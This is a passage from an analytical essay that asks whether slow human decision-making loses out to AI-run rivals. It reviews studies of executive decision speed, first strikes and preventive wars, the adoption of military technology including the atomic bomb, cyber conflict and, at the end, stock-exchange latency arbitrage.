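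Mansfield had noticed something similar in manufacturing. Some innovators launched products that rivals could copy for two thirds of the cost, and still expected to profit because the rivals lacked a well-known brand or faced other barriers. A company whose rivals trail it by four months in capability can therefore have a much longer commercial lead, which gives it more time to deliberate. A company with a billion weekly users can hold back a model for a few months and expect to keep most of them, but a start-up whose only asset is a slightly better model may have about seven weeks to decide.

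## Studies of how fast executives decide

Entry dates and lead times show when a firm's product reached the market, but not how long its managers deliberated first. Since the 1980s, a smaller body of research has studied this directly by asking executives how long a strategic choice took, or how quickly they tend to decide, and comparing the answers with the company's performance. Companies that decide faster usually do somewhat better, but it is much less clear how much of the difference comes from their speed.

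### Eight makers of microcomputers

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when technology and demand were changing unusually fast. Her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management, asking when an issue first came up, what they did about it and when. She timed ten strategic decisions from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. This measure is very close to decision speed as defined for Tarnell.

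| Firm (pseudonym) | Months to decide | Options considered | Return on sales, 1984 | The following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | −33% | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | 9% | Sold shares to the public |
| Zap | 3 | 4 | 8% | Sales up 50%, sold shares to the public |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | −1,280% | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | −9% | New chief executive, sales up 50%, 5.9% return |
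| Neutron | 12 | 2 | −31% | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | 2 | −1% | Sales down 1%, 3.5% return |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | −20% | Sales down 30%, still losing money |

Eisenhardt calls the first four firms fast and the last four slow, and reports average decision times of 2.8 and 14 months. The durations she lists average 2.4 and 12 months per decision, but by both sets of averages the slow firms took five times as long. Tarnell's five months would fall between the two groups.

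Eisenhardt found that fast teams considered more options than slow ones, an average of 3.2 per decision against two, and compared them side by side. Earlier writers had assumed that fast teams save time by considering few options, gathering little information and letting a powerful boss choose. Zap, for example, expected to run short of cash, so it negotiated with several possible partners while also looking into bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When its preferred partner pulled out, it quickly made a deal with its second choice. Presidential spent nine months on a single product option, and when that collapsed it needed another five months to find a new one.

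The fast teams also used more information, mostly about what was happening at the time. They tracked bookings, cash, stock and engineering milestones daily or weekly, and averaged 2.5 operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow firms. When a big decision came up, they already knew the business well. Omicron's executives, by contrast, spent about six months preparing a forecast of technical trends. Tarnell's managers, who order a market forecast and wait a month for it, behave a little like Omicron's.

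Concentrating power in one person didn't reliably save time. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on a plan for most of a year, and then his colleagues rejected it. With a deadline less than a month away, he forced through a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. Fast teams argued as much as slow ones, but if they tried to agree and couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible for that area. At Presidential, which insisted on consensus, executives debated one partnership for a year, until several who opposed it had left the company.

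Much of the slow firms' time therefore went on waiting for agreement, for a deadline or for someone to resign. A company can spend a year on a decision and still make it carelessly, as Alpha did. A human board facing an AI-run rival could get rid of much of the waiting without giving up its authority. Suppose Tarnell cut its deliberation from four months to six weeks, about the time Triumph needed to choose a new product. If AI did the ordinary work ten times faster for both companies, Tarnell would reach the shops in eight months and the AI-run rival in six and a half. At its old pace, Tarnell would have needed ten and a half. Without the regulator, though, Tarnell would still take twice as long as the rival, three months rather than one and a half.

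The fast firms did better than the slow ones, especially in the year after the study. Eisenhardt suggests this is because opportunities in a fast-moving industry disappear quickly, and because executives who make few decisions have few chances to learn from them. But she calls the evidence on performance "tenuous", since so much else affects how a company does. Two of the four fast firms were losing a lot of money in 1984, and Alpha became profitable after a slow decision. She also drew her conclusion from only these eight firms, so it needed testing on others.

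Executives at Omicron blamed much of the company's trouble on a chief executive who put decisions off. His replacement sped them up, and within a year the company had gone from a loss to a profit. But the new chief executive changed other things too, so we can't infer from the recovery what faster decisions would have achieved under the old one.

### A test on 318 chief executives

Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast strategic decision-making predicted a firm's later growth and profit. Growth in later years can't have caused a company's earlier speed. A survey taken on a single day couldn't show whether fast decisions helped companies do well or companies decided quickly because they were already doing well and could absorb a mistake.

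Decision speed and company performance can share a cause even when they are measured four years apart. A company with excellent managers in 1996 probably still had good ones in 2000, and they may have both decided quickly and run the business well. Firms that closed during those four years may also have dropped out of the data, which would then omit the worst consequences of both haste and delay.

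In Baum and Wally's statistical model, a firm's circumstances affect how fast its executives decide, which in turn affects its performance. These circumstances include how fast the firm's market changes, how much room the market gives it to grow, how far power is centralised and how much the firm relies on formal rules. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) says that Baum and Wally's study used hypothetical choices. An executive who would approve an imaginary acquisition in a week might take much longer over a real one, with a sceptical board to persuade and a career at stake.

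### What 127 studies found on average

The broadest evidence comes from *Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 239 estimates from 127 studies. The average association with performance was positive for decision speed (0.21), implementation speed (0.22) and response speed (0.10).

These numbers are easiest to interpret as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with speed. If speed and performance both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the correlation *r* also gives the chance that a firm of above-median speed has above-median performance:

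1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

| Kind of speed | Correlation with performance | Share of variation | Chance that a faster-than-median firm has above-median performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57% |
| Implementation | 0.22 | 4.8% | 57% |
| Response | 0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |

So of 100 firms that decide faster than the median, about 57 perform above the median, compared with about 43 of 100 slower firms. By the same formula, the faster of two randomly chosen firms has about a 57% chance of being the better performer.

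The association looks more serious at the extremes. A firm that decides more slowly than about 98% of others, two standard deviations below the average speed, has about a one in three chance of performing above the median and about a 10% chance of being among the worst-performing 5% of firms. A firm equally far above the average speed has a less than 2% chance of being in that bottom group. If speed caused all of this difference, very slow decision-making would be a real danger to a company, even though many slow companies would be fine.

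Decision speed accounts for about 4% of the variation in performance here, while entry order accounted for 2 to 3% of the variation in profitability among mature businesses in the PIMS data. The comparison is loose because performance covers many things. In an appeal for data for a meta-analysis of organisational speed, Kolev invited studies that measured performance by return on assets, sales growth or even the success of a project. Kolev also asked for unpublished results, which is sensible because journals may be less willing to publish a study that finds no relationship, and an average of published studies alone could then be too high.

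Implementation speed has almost the same association with performance as decision speed. If both associations were causal, a company could gain about as much by carrying out its strategy faster as by choosing it faster. It could hand engineering and logistics to AI and leave strategy with its board. Response speed has the weakest association, although much of the alarm about AI-run rivals concerns firms that can't respond to an attack in time. The three averages come from different mixtures of studies and measures, and rougher measures usually produce lower correlations, so part of the gap between 0.21 and 0.10 may come from these differences.

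An average can also combine firms that speed helps with firms that it hurts. Kolev and colleagues found that the associations vary with a firm's circumstances and with researchers' methods. For example, correlations of 0.5 in half the studies and −0.08 in the other half would average 0.21. A board that relied on that average would be wrong in half of all cases.

### When speed hurts

Shepherd and colleagues tested whether the effect of decision speed depends on a firm's market. They surveyed 117 British companies with 50 to 489 employees, in industries from aerospace to funeral services. Each company picked one recent strategic decision, and the researchers questioned two senior managers about it separately. One rated how quickly the company had decided, both in general and relative to rivals, and the other rated how good the decision turned out to be.

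On average, speed had no statistically significant effect on decision quality. But speed mattered a good deal in fast-changing markets, where its effect depended on whether the market was munificent (with plenty of resources and room to grow) or hostile (with little of either, so that one mistake could ruin a company).

| | Munificent market | Hostile market |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast-changing** | Faster decisions were better | Faster decisions were worse |
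| **Stable** | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In a munificent market, a company that makes a bad choice has the money to correct it and will soon get another opportunity. Rivals are also busy with their own opportunities, so fewer copy a good move. In a hostile market, a firm can't afford many corrections, and rivals imitate quickly. Similarly, the theory of waiting predicts that more information is worth most when the outcome is uncertain and the firm can't undo its choice.

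Shepherd and colleagues found that fast human decisions turned out worse in markets that both change quickly and threaten a firm's survival. People who warn that slow firms will lose to AI-run rivals usually have this kind of market in mind. Eisenhardt's study of the microcomputer industry doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. That industry was also changing quickly, but demand was growing at double-digit rates, so at least some of its firms had room to recover from a mistake.

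The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If speed made no difference in fast-changing, hostile markets, a result at least that strong would still occur by chance about three times in 100, and the researchers looked at seven combinations of conditions. The model explained 33% of the variation in decision quality, rising to 38% when it allowed for how the two market features interact. That gain is modest, and so is the sample size. A study of 117 firms would also miss a true correlation of 0.21 nearly four times in ten, so finding no average effect doesn't contradict the meta-analysis.

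Surveys of decision quality could underestimate how much slow decisions hurt a company's performance. Presidential's executives thought they had chosen a good product and that the only problem was how long they had taken. A manager with that opinion might rate the decision highly even as the company lost sales because of the delay.

A firm can also keep speeding up until its decisions get worse. In *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability*, Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues (2019) describe a "speed trap" that Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning identified in 2002, in which fast decision-making reinforces itself at the expense of the content of the firm's decisions. According to Shepherd and colleagues, the company Perlow's team studied entered an escalating cycle of rapid decisions and went bankrupt.

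Suppose Tarnell rushes out its translating aid after two weeks' thought and the aid mistranslates medical words. Managers now have to decide within days whether to recall it, what to tell audiologists and how to pay for repairs. That leaves them less time to think about the next product, so they rush it too. Each quick decision seems necessary to them because the previous one created a real emergency. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a company can go bankrupt through haste as well as through the kind of delay that lost Neutron its market.

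Deciding quickly may be especially risky for new companies. Shepherd and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Forbes, which found that new firms that made strategic decisions quickly were less likely to survive. They suggest that small firms, though usually quick, may lack the accumulated knowledge to be both fast and thorough. Lieberman advises start-ups to enter markets first, but a founder might sensibly do that and still take time deciding how.

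Carrying out a strategy quickly also has drawbacks. Dykes and colleagues report that in one study, how fast merging companies integrated their businesses had no significant relationship with performance. In another, companies that expanded their alliances quickly were less profitable, though the difference was smaller for those that formed alliances regularly and could learn from them. Firms that launch products too quickly may take sales from their own existing products or let quality fall. The average of 0.22 for implementation speed is therefore not a reason to do everything faster.

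### Why fast firms might do better anyway

An executive who reports on both speed and success may remember decisions as faster if the company is thriving and slower if it is struggling. The answers would then show a correlation even if both kinds of company took equally long to decide. Eisenhardt reduced this risk by asking for dates and events instead of impressions, and by comparing several people's accounts. Shepherd and colleagues reduced it by taking speed and quality ratings from different managers. Vague questions add random error to the measurements of speed or performance, which makes a real relationship look weaker. The average of 0.21 could therefore be too high or too low.

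Selection effects are harder to remove. Suppose good teamwork makes executives both faster and more successful, and speed itself has no effect on performance. If teamwork has a correlation of 0.5 with decision speed and 0.42 with performance, then speed and performance will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, the same as the average in the meta-analysis. In that case, a company with poor teamwork would gain nothing by deciding faster.

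There is some evidence of a shared cause like this. *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, a 2023 article by Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, used data on 117 strategic decisions and interviews with six top managers to study "behavioural integration", the degree to which senior managers share information, work closely together and decide jointly. The article concludes that behavioural integration makes decisions both faster and better. Colleagues who talk constantly need less time to explain a problem to one another, and they have less reason to hide information or undermine a decision afterwards. Eisenhardt's fast firms also had more experienced advisers and better knowledge of their own operations than the slow ones. Any of these strengths could raise performance without speeding up decisions.

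Selection can also hide a benefit of speed. Companies in trouble sometimes have to decide quickly, as Triumph did when a new chief executive took over a business that was losing a third of its sales revenue. If many of the fast decisions in a sample come from companies in crisis, speed will look less useful than it is.

Samples that leave out failed firms could mislead in the opposite direction. In an invented example, 30 of 100 fast firms fail, and 15 of 100 slow ones do. The surviving fast firms earn an average return of 12% and the surviving slow firms earn 9%, so a survey of survivors would find that fast firms do better. But if each failed firm loses 20%, the average return is 2.4% for all the fast firms and about 4.7% for all the slow ones. Forbes's result for new firms is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

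The studies also tend not to test whether faster decisions lead to earlier effective moves. Dykes and colleagues point out that studies of decision speed and performance haven't accounted for what firms do after the initial decision. A board might commit in six weeks and then wait three years for its factory. Researchers would still record a fast decision, and any later success would appear to support speed, even if the product came out no sooner.

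Finally, all of these companies decided at human speed. The fastest decisions in Eisenhardt's sample took six weeks, and her slow group took five times as long as her fast group. Going from six weeks to an afternoon would be about a hundredfold change, and we can't reliably extrapolate a correlation measured across ordinary companies that far. The gain might level off once decisions no longer delay the rest of the work. It might also grow, because an AI could be fast without skipping the analysis that hurried people skip. The largest firm in Eisenhardt's sample had 500 employees and the largest in the British survey had 489, so neither study is much evidence about governments or multinational companies, where a decision may have to pass through many more people.

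## States: first strikes and early adoption of military technology

A government's rivals may also act while it deliberates, and the government can lose far more than market share. The standard databases of wars record who attacked and who won, but not how long each government took to decide. Political scientists can at least use them to test whether the side that attacks first tends to win.

### Do the states that start wars win them?

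*Is War Rational?*, by Lindley and Schildkraut, covers 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The states that started these wars won 55% of them and lost 30%, and the rest had no clear winner. Initiators won 73% of the wars up to 1900 but only 43% of the 47 after that. Of the 23 wars after 1945, they won 33%.

Lindley and Schildkraut at one point describe that last figure as a 67% loss rate for initiators since 1945, but their own table divides the 67% into 39% losses and 28% draws or unclear results. One of their two databases has eight wins, nine losses and six draws. With so few wars, the underlying win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 57%. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large drop from the nineteenth century.

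In 1994 Wang and Ray had found better results for initiators. In just over 100 wars involving great powers since 1495, initiators won a little more than half of them in each of the first three centuries, 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth.

The two studies agree about the nineteenth century but differ widely on the twentieth, perhaps partly because they cover different wars. Great powers can often pick much weaker opponents, while Lindley and Schildkraut's sample also includes wars between smaller states.

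The studies also differ in what counts as starting a war. Lindley and Schildkraut combined two databases. In Correlates of War (COW), the initiator is the side that first attacked in strength. In Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID), it is the state that took the first military action, even a threat, so Poland is listed as the initiator of the Second World War. MID also labels a state "revisionist" if it wanted to overturn the existing order. Lindley and Schildkraut usually treat the revisionist state as the initiator because they want to know which side chose war, but the other side struck first in 15 of the 79 wars.

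They also recalculated the win rates under the alternative definitions.

| State counted as the initiator | Source for the result | All wars | Up to 1900 | After 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist state (main result) | Average of both | 55% | 73% | 43% |
| First to attack in strength | COW | 62% | 75% | 53% |
| First to attack in strength | MID | 50% | 66% | 38% |
| First to take any military action | COW | 54% | 69% | 43% |
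| First to take any military action | MID | 46% | 56% | 38% |

The rows for the first state to attack in strength come closest to measuring first strikes. By COW's results, those states won 25 wars after 1900, lost 15 and drew seven. Excluding draws, they won about 62%, close to Wang and Ray's 67%. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from coding rather than a real difference between great powers and other states. The win rate falls after 1900 under every definition.

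Even a high win rate wouldn't prove that attacking first helps, because stronger states may be more willing to attack. Initiators with at least three times their target's power won 62% of their wars, while other initiators won about half or slightly less. Win rates also depend on which disputes become wars. If everyone can see who would win, the weaker side will usually make concessions, and the dispute never enters the database. Wars tend to happen when both sides think they have a chance, so initiators might win only about half the time even if striking first is a real help.

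Whether a state attacked first is an even poorer measure of how fast it decided. An attacker can usually choose the date, so it can deliberate for as long as it likes, while the defender may have to respond within hours. Japan's leaders debated war with the United States for months in 1941 before they attacked Pearl Harbor. Some attackers don't even expect to win on the battlefield. Many historians think Egyptian president Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 mainly to create international pressure for a settlement.

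Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they attribute the falling win rate to miscalculation and misperception. If they are right, governments have increasingly started wars that they would have avoided with better judgement. More time might not have improved that judgement, and a list of wars leaves out opportunities that governments lost by hesitating. But these figures give no evidence that attackers lost because they decided too slowly.

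### When the enemy may be about to attack

Deliberation time should matter most when an attack is only days away. A war is pre-emptive if a state starts it on clear evidence that the enemy is about to attack. It is preventive if the state thinks war will come eventually and would rather fight before the enemy grows stronger. A government that takes four months to decide can't pre-empt an attack that is days away, but it may have years to deliberate about a preventive war.

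The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Betts writes in *Striking First* (2003) that Reiter counted only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, got a much larger number with a different method. He sorted the same 79 wars by whether each side wanted to change the existing order (revisionist) or was content with it, reasoning that a contented state would attack a revisionist one only if it felt threatened.

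| | Defender was revisionist | Defender was content |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker was revisionist** | 9 wars, possibly pre-emptive or preventive | 53 wars, neither |
| **Attacker was content** | 15 wars, pre-emptive or preventive | 2 wars, probably pre-emptive or preventive |

The 15 clear cases make up 19% of the wars, and adding all 11 uncertain ones raises the share to 33%. To narrow the range, Lindley compared the two sides' power. The attacker had an average of 70% of the two sides' combined power in the 53 wars of aggression and 45% in the 15 clear cases. The average for the 11 uncertain wars works out at about 52%, roughly what we would expect if eight resembled the clear cases and three were wars of aggression. Adding those eight to the 15 clear cases gives 23 wars, or 29%.

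This is a loose inference, since a strong state can fear an attack and a weak one can be aggressive. The method also produces some odd results, such as classifying the Vietnam War as pre-emptive or preventive because the databases record the United States as attacking a revisionist North Vietnam.

Lindley's count of between 10 and 20 wars after 1900 includes both pre-emptive and preventive wars, because his data don't show how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. Reiter counted only pre-emptive wars and found three. If those three are the only pre-emptive wars, most of the others in Lindley's count were preventive, and the governments that started them had time to think.

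Lindley's figures are weak evidence that striking first helps. The contented states that attacked revisionist ones had less than half the power, but they won seven wars and lost five or six. Lindley suggests that whoever strikes first may often gain a military advantage. Fifteen wars are too few to settle the question, and a weak state that expected a surprise attack to fail would probably not have launched one.

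Betts finds only one war in which pre-emption was clearly right, Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, and Israel was small enough for an Arab offensive to cut it into pieces. Israel also needed its reservists to match the Arab armies, but couldn't keep them away from their civilian jobs for long without ruining its economy. Waiting therefore hurt Israel whatever Egypt did next. The Israeli cabinet put off the decision in late May while it looked for support abroad, but the attack still succeeded. A delay of four months would have done much more harm.

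Betts uses the First World War to show how pre-emption can go wrong. The great powers had built their war plans around rapid mobilisation, so once one began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow or be caught unprepared. They hoped for a short, successful war, but the result was catastrophic. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, President Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike but settled on a naval blockade after most of a week's discussion.

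Reiter's count also leaves out pre-emptive attacks that a state should have made but didn't. Betts thinks there are many. The United States would have been justified, for example, in sinking the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor. But American forces hadn't found the carriers, so quicker decisions in Washington wouldn't have helped. An AI system that detected the fleet might have helped, even if it had to wait an hour for a human to approve the attack.

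### What a preventive war has to achieve

For preventive war, the case for speed is weaker. Betts's main objection is that the costs of starting a war are certain, while the war it is meant to prevent may never come. Suppose attacking now costs *S*, a later war would cost *L*, the chance of that later war is *p*, and the chance that attacking now removes the threat is *q*. Attacking is the cheaper choice only if

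*p* × *q* × *L* > *S*.

If a later war would cause four times the losses of attacking now, and the attack is sure to prevent that war, attacking lowers expected losses only if the later war is more than 25% likely. If the attack has only an even chance of working, the later war has to be more than 50% likely.

Betts doubts that either probability is usually high. Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956 was a military success, but he thinks it embittered Egypt and helped cause the 1967 war. He couldn't find any good example of a preventive war. The best case he can imagine is hypothetical, a French attack on Germany when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. No one at the time thought another world war was inevitable, so France lacked a good estimate of *p*, and deciding faster wouldn't have provided one.

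Waiting sometimes removes the threat. In the early 1950s, some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. They were worried about Stalin, who died in 1953. Others considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s China was a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. As in the theory of waiting to invest, delay was valuable because governments learned something from it, and no amount of computing in 1950 could have established when Stalin would die.

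### Who gains from a new weapon

A state can also move first by fielding a new technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. Japan and the United States transformed naval warfare by using theirs as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. Horowitz uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to explain his theory of adoption capacity, which he set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010).

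In Horowitz's theory, how fast a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on what it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The financial factors include the unit price and whether the technology has civilian uses, since companies spread a technology faster when they can profit from it. The organisational factors include whether the innovation changes what a military sees as its main task and whether it threatens the military's leaders.

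Only rich countries could buy aircraft carriers, and their navies also had to learn to launch and recover planes at sea and coordinate them with other ships. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to become competent. The navies that learned to use carriers well could therefore keep their lead for a long time, but the navy that built the first carriers did not gain that lead.

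Britain was held back by its earlier success. It had the world's best battleship fleet, commanded by admirals who had made their careers in battleships, so it had the most to lose by treating them as obsolete. This resembles incumbent inertia in companies, and faster deliberation wouldn't necessarily have overcome it. An AI adviser might have identified the carrier's potential sooner, but one that learned from a battleship navy's records might instead have recommended better planes for spotting the battleships' gunfire.

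Deciding four months sooner would also have made little difference to a navy that needed twenty years to learn carrier operations, because it would have saved less than 2% of the time. In the terms used for Tarnell, most of the work was training crews and changing careers, and some of that takes as long as a junior officer takes to become an admiral.

Horowitz gives other examples in which several countries had the same equipment. Every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move armies quickly. In 1940, Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Germany won the Battle of France because it knew better how to use them together.

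### Will a lead in military AI last?

Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have uses in almost every industry. Writing in 2018, he considers two possible futures for the single-purpose AI systems of the time.

If the most important military AI is similar to commercial AI, it will spread quickly, because firms in many countries will copy it and governments can then adapt it. An early adopter's advantage will shrink, and armies may end up with systems of similar quality and compete on numbers. But if the most valuable military systems have no civilian counterpart, rivals will find them harder to copy, and the first country to field them could gain much more. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Leaders could also keep their advantage if only the richest countries can afford the computing needed to train the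 best models.

As of 2026, companies lead the development of AI and their rivals tend to catch up within months, which favours rapid spread. But few countries could match what the leading developers spend, which could slow it. Horowitz's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that an early lead in general-purpose AI will last, but it does not show that leads in military AI will generally be short.

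The Department of War plans to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release, but rivals can often get those models too. Any advantage would have to come from using them better, and an armed force may need years to retrain its people and rewrite its plans. Horowitz thinks leading militaries find this especially hard, and can believe they are ahead until it is too late. The US Navy, for instance, chose to buy a drone that refuels crewed aircraft instead of developing an armed, stealthy one that might have replaced some of them.

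Horowitz expects governments to feel pressure to hurry whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, they will fear that a rival is gaining an advantage they can't copy, and if it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to race to keep up. A government can watch a rival build a carrier but can't easily measure the rival's progress in AI, so it may assume the worst. The pressure to move fast can therefore be strong even where moving first brings no lasting gain.

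Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a general-purpose technology matters most through how widely a country uses it, and that spreading it takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was outstanding in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead of the other industrial powers. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many American industries. On his account, a country gains more by training large numbers of ordinary engineers than by having a few brilliant inventors or dominating one new industry.

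Ding's argument suggests that a country could take extra time over its most important decisions about AI and still come out ahead, provided its companies, hospitals and farms adopted the technology widely. But the argument concerns the gradual growth of economies, so it would offer little reassurance to a state facing a sudden military breakthrough. The shortage of skilled people that slowed the spread of past technologies might also matter less if AI could do much of the work of installing AI.

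### Four years alone with the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the obvious counterexample to the idea that military leads are worth little. From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, only the United States had one, and no other state could threaten American cities in the same way. This one weapon made the United States stronger than any rival in a way that tanks or carriers never could.

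The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much it contributed compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war. It may also have made Stalin more careful. When he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers supplied the city by air, and he didn't shoot down their planes. But the American monopoly on the bomb didn't prevent the blockade or the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia that year, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

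*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, concludes that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly, and that proposals for preventive war never got a serious hearing. Betts gives those proposals slightly more weight, at least for the early 1950s, after the monopoly had ended. A secretary of the navy, a senator and a general all promoted an attack on the Soviet Union, and studies early in the Eisenhower administration considered one, but none of the proposals got very far.

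The United States also faced practical obstacles. It had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. Overwhelming technical superiority is of limited use to a state that can't build enough of the weapon or isn't willing to kill millions of people with it.

Slow deliberation was not why the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. The monopoly lasted four years, and four months of discussion about how to use it would have taken up about 8% of that time. If American leaders had decided much faster, they would still have faced the same small arsenal and the same moral objections. A government without those objections might have attacked, but Betts thinks that in hindsight the proposals to attack look "fatally reckless".

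The bomb also shows how hard it is to keep a technology exclusive. Horowitz would expect it to spread slowly because it was expensive, had only military uses at first and was among the most closely guarded secrets, and for most countries it did. But Soviet spies stole enough of the design to help their country catch up in four years.

People who expect a decisive lead in AI can reply that the bomb was different. Having atomic bombs didn't make it much easier to invent better ones, so the American lead didn't compound as an AI lead might. An AI lead might also be easier to use, because a state that could disable its adversary's weapons without killing anyone would face fewer moral objections than one that had to destroy cities.

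These are serious points, and the history of the bomb can't refute them. They depend on whether AI progress compounds and whether a state could turn better AI into working weapons before its rivals responded. Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead in artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities or better) that it could lock in its position before others caught up. But he made that judgement only briefly, in an article about much more limited systems.

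In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give another state a strategic monopoly, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Such sabotage would be preventive war in Betts's sense, or close to it, and would raise the same question of how anyone could know that the threat was real. Moving fast could also make a state less safe, because a project that looks likely to succeed soon gives rivals a stronger reason to attack.

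The effect of slow deliberation also depends on how long the lead lasts. A state with a four-year lead can spend four months deciding how to use it and still have 44 months left, while the same delay would use up a four-month lead. But a lead that short would leave little time to build and deploy new weapons, so even a government that decided instantly might not be able to do much with it.

### Fast engagements and slow strategy

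War involves decisions on very different timescales. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile. Operational decisions link engagements into a campaign, and strategic decisions settle the state's aims and whether it should fight. A claim about the speed of war can be true at one level and false at another.

Cyber conflict is a good place to look for a difference because so much of it happens inside computers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers how AI might change each of dozens of claims that scholars and officials have made about cyber conflict. His results are reasoned predictions rather than measurements, and he calls them preliminary.

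Many cyber tactics, such as scanning a network, are already so quick that Lohn doesn't expect AI to speed them up much. Signals can't travel faster than light, and an attacker may have to go slowly to avoid detection. He expects larger gains in work that still takes skilled people a long time, like finding software vulnerabilities, working out how a program functions, and writing patches.

Campaigns take much longer than the individual actions in them, because people and bureaucracies have to weigh the consequences. Lohn thinks this will continue for as long as humans want to control the agents that act for them. Handing more decisions to machines would probably shorten the delays, but even superhuman machines might not eliminate them, because the people affected by a cyber operation may have conflicting, unstated preferences that someone has to find out. He thinks the pace of strategy depends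 more on how brazen a government is and how willing it is to delegate than on how capable its AI is.

Suppose a human-run state needs two weeks of technical work and one week of political and legal approval for a cyber operation. An AI-run rival that skips the approval takes 14 days instead of 21, so the human-run state takes 1.5 times as long. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster for both, the human-run state needs 8.4 days and its rival 1.4, which is six times as long. The claim about slow deliberation is probably strongest for cyber operations, because they need no factories and little else may slow the rival.

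Lohn points out that attackers need accounts and online identities, which can take time to make look legitimate. If these preparations add five days that neither state can shorten, the human-run state needs 13.4 days and its rival 6.4, so the ratio drops to about two. But attackers can do much of this work in advance, and approval then becomes the main delay again.

A state that takes several times longer to launch an operation doesn't necessarily lose the conflict. Lohn notes that advantages in cyberspace tend not to last, because defenders can repair the weakness an attacker has used, and attackers can soon find another. He expects AI to speed up this turnover. AI could also spread expertise that only a few countries have now, which would narrow the gap between the most capable countries and the others. A state that acted a week late would miss some opportunities but would probably get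 others.

Lohn does report that strategic gains in cyber conflict have tended to go to the more aggressive side. He suggests this may be because attackers have so far faced only small penalties, and that it could change if an attack provoked a military response. But aggression doesn't require speed, since a government can spend a year planning an audacious attack. A government that retaliates within minutes may hit the wrong country, because it often takes a long time to find out who was responsible for an intrusion.

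A government can also do its deliberating before an attack. It might spend months deciding which systems its defensive AI may shut down, and under what conditions, and then let the AI act within those limits in milliseconds. This works less well if nobody anticipated that kind of attack, or if the response could start a wider war.

The levels also affect each other. Horowitz expects that fighting at machine speed could greatly increase the pace of military operations, even if humans still make the final decisions about lethal force. If battles end sooner, leaders have less time between them to change strategy. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940. A government that needed five months to approve a new strategy, as Tarnell does for a new hearing aid, would not have approved one before the surrender.

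## Contests between machines and trials of AI as strategist

In share trading, computers compete over margins of a few millionths of a second. These contests are the best evidence that speed by itself can decide who wins.

### A race on the London Stock Exchange

A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell each share. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell 1,000 shares in London at £10.00 each, and the price of an American share-index future jumps in Chicago. London prices tend to follow, so the shares are now worth £10.01. The firm's offer is out of date, or stale, and whoever accepts it makes £10.

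Several firms' computers detect this at almost the same moment. Some send orders to buy at £10.00, and the firm that made the offer tries to cancel it. The exchange handles messages about a share one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order comes first, the buyer gets the shares for £10 less than they are worth, at the seller's expense. If the cancellation comes first, the seller avoids the loss. The exchange then notifies the others that they were too late. Traders call this latency arbitrage. The firms all had the same information and differed only in how soon their messages arrived.

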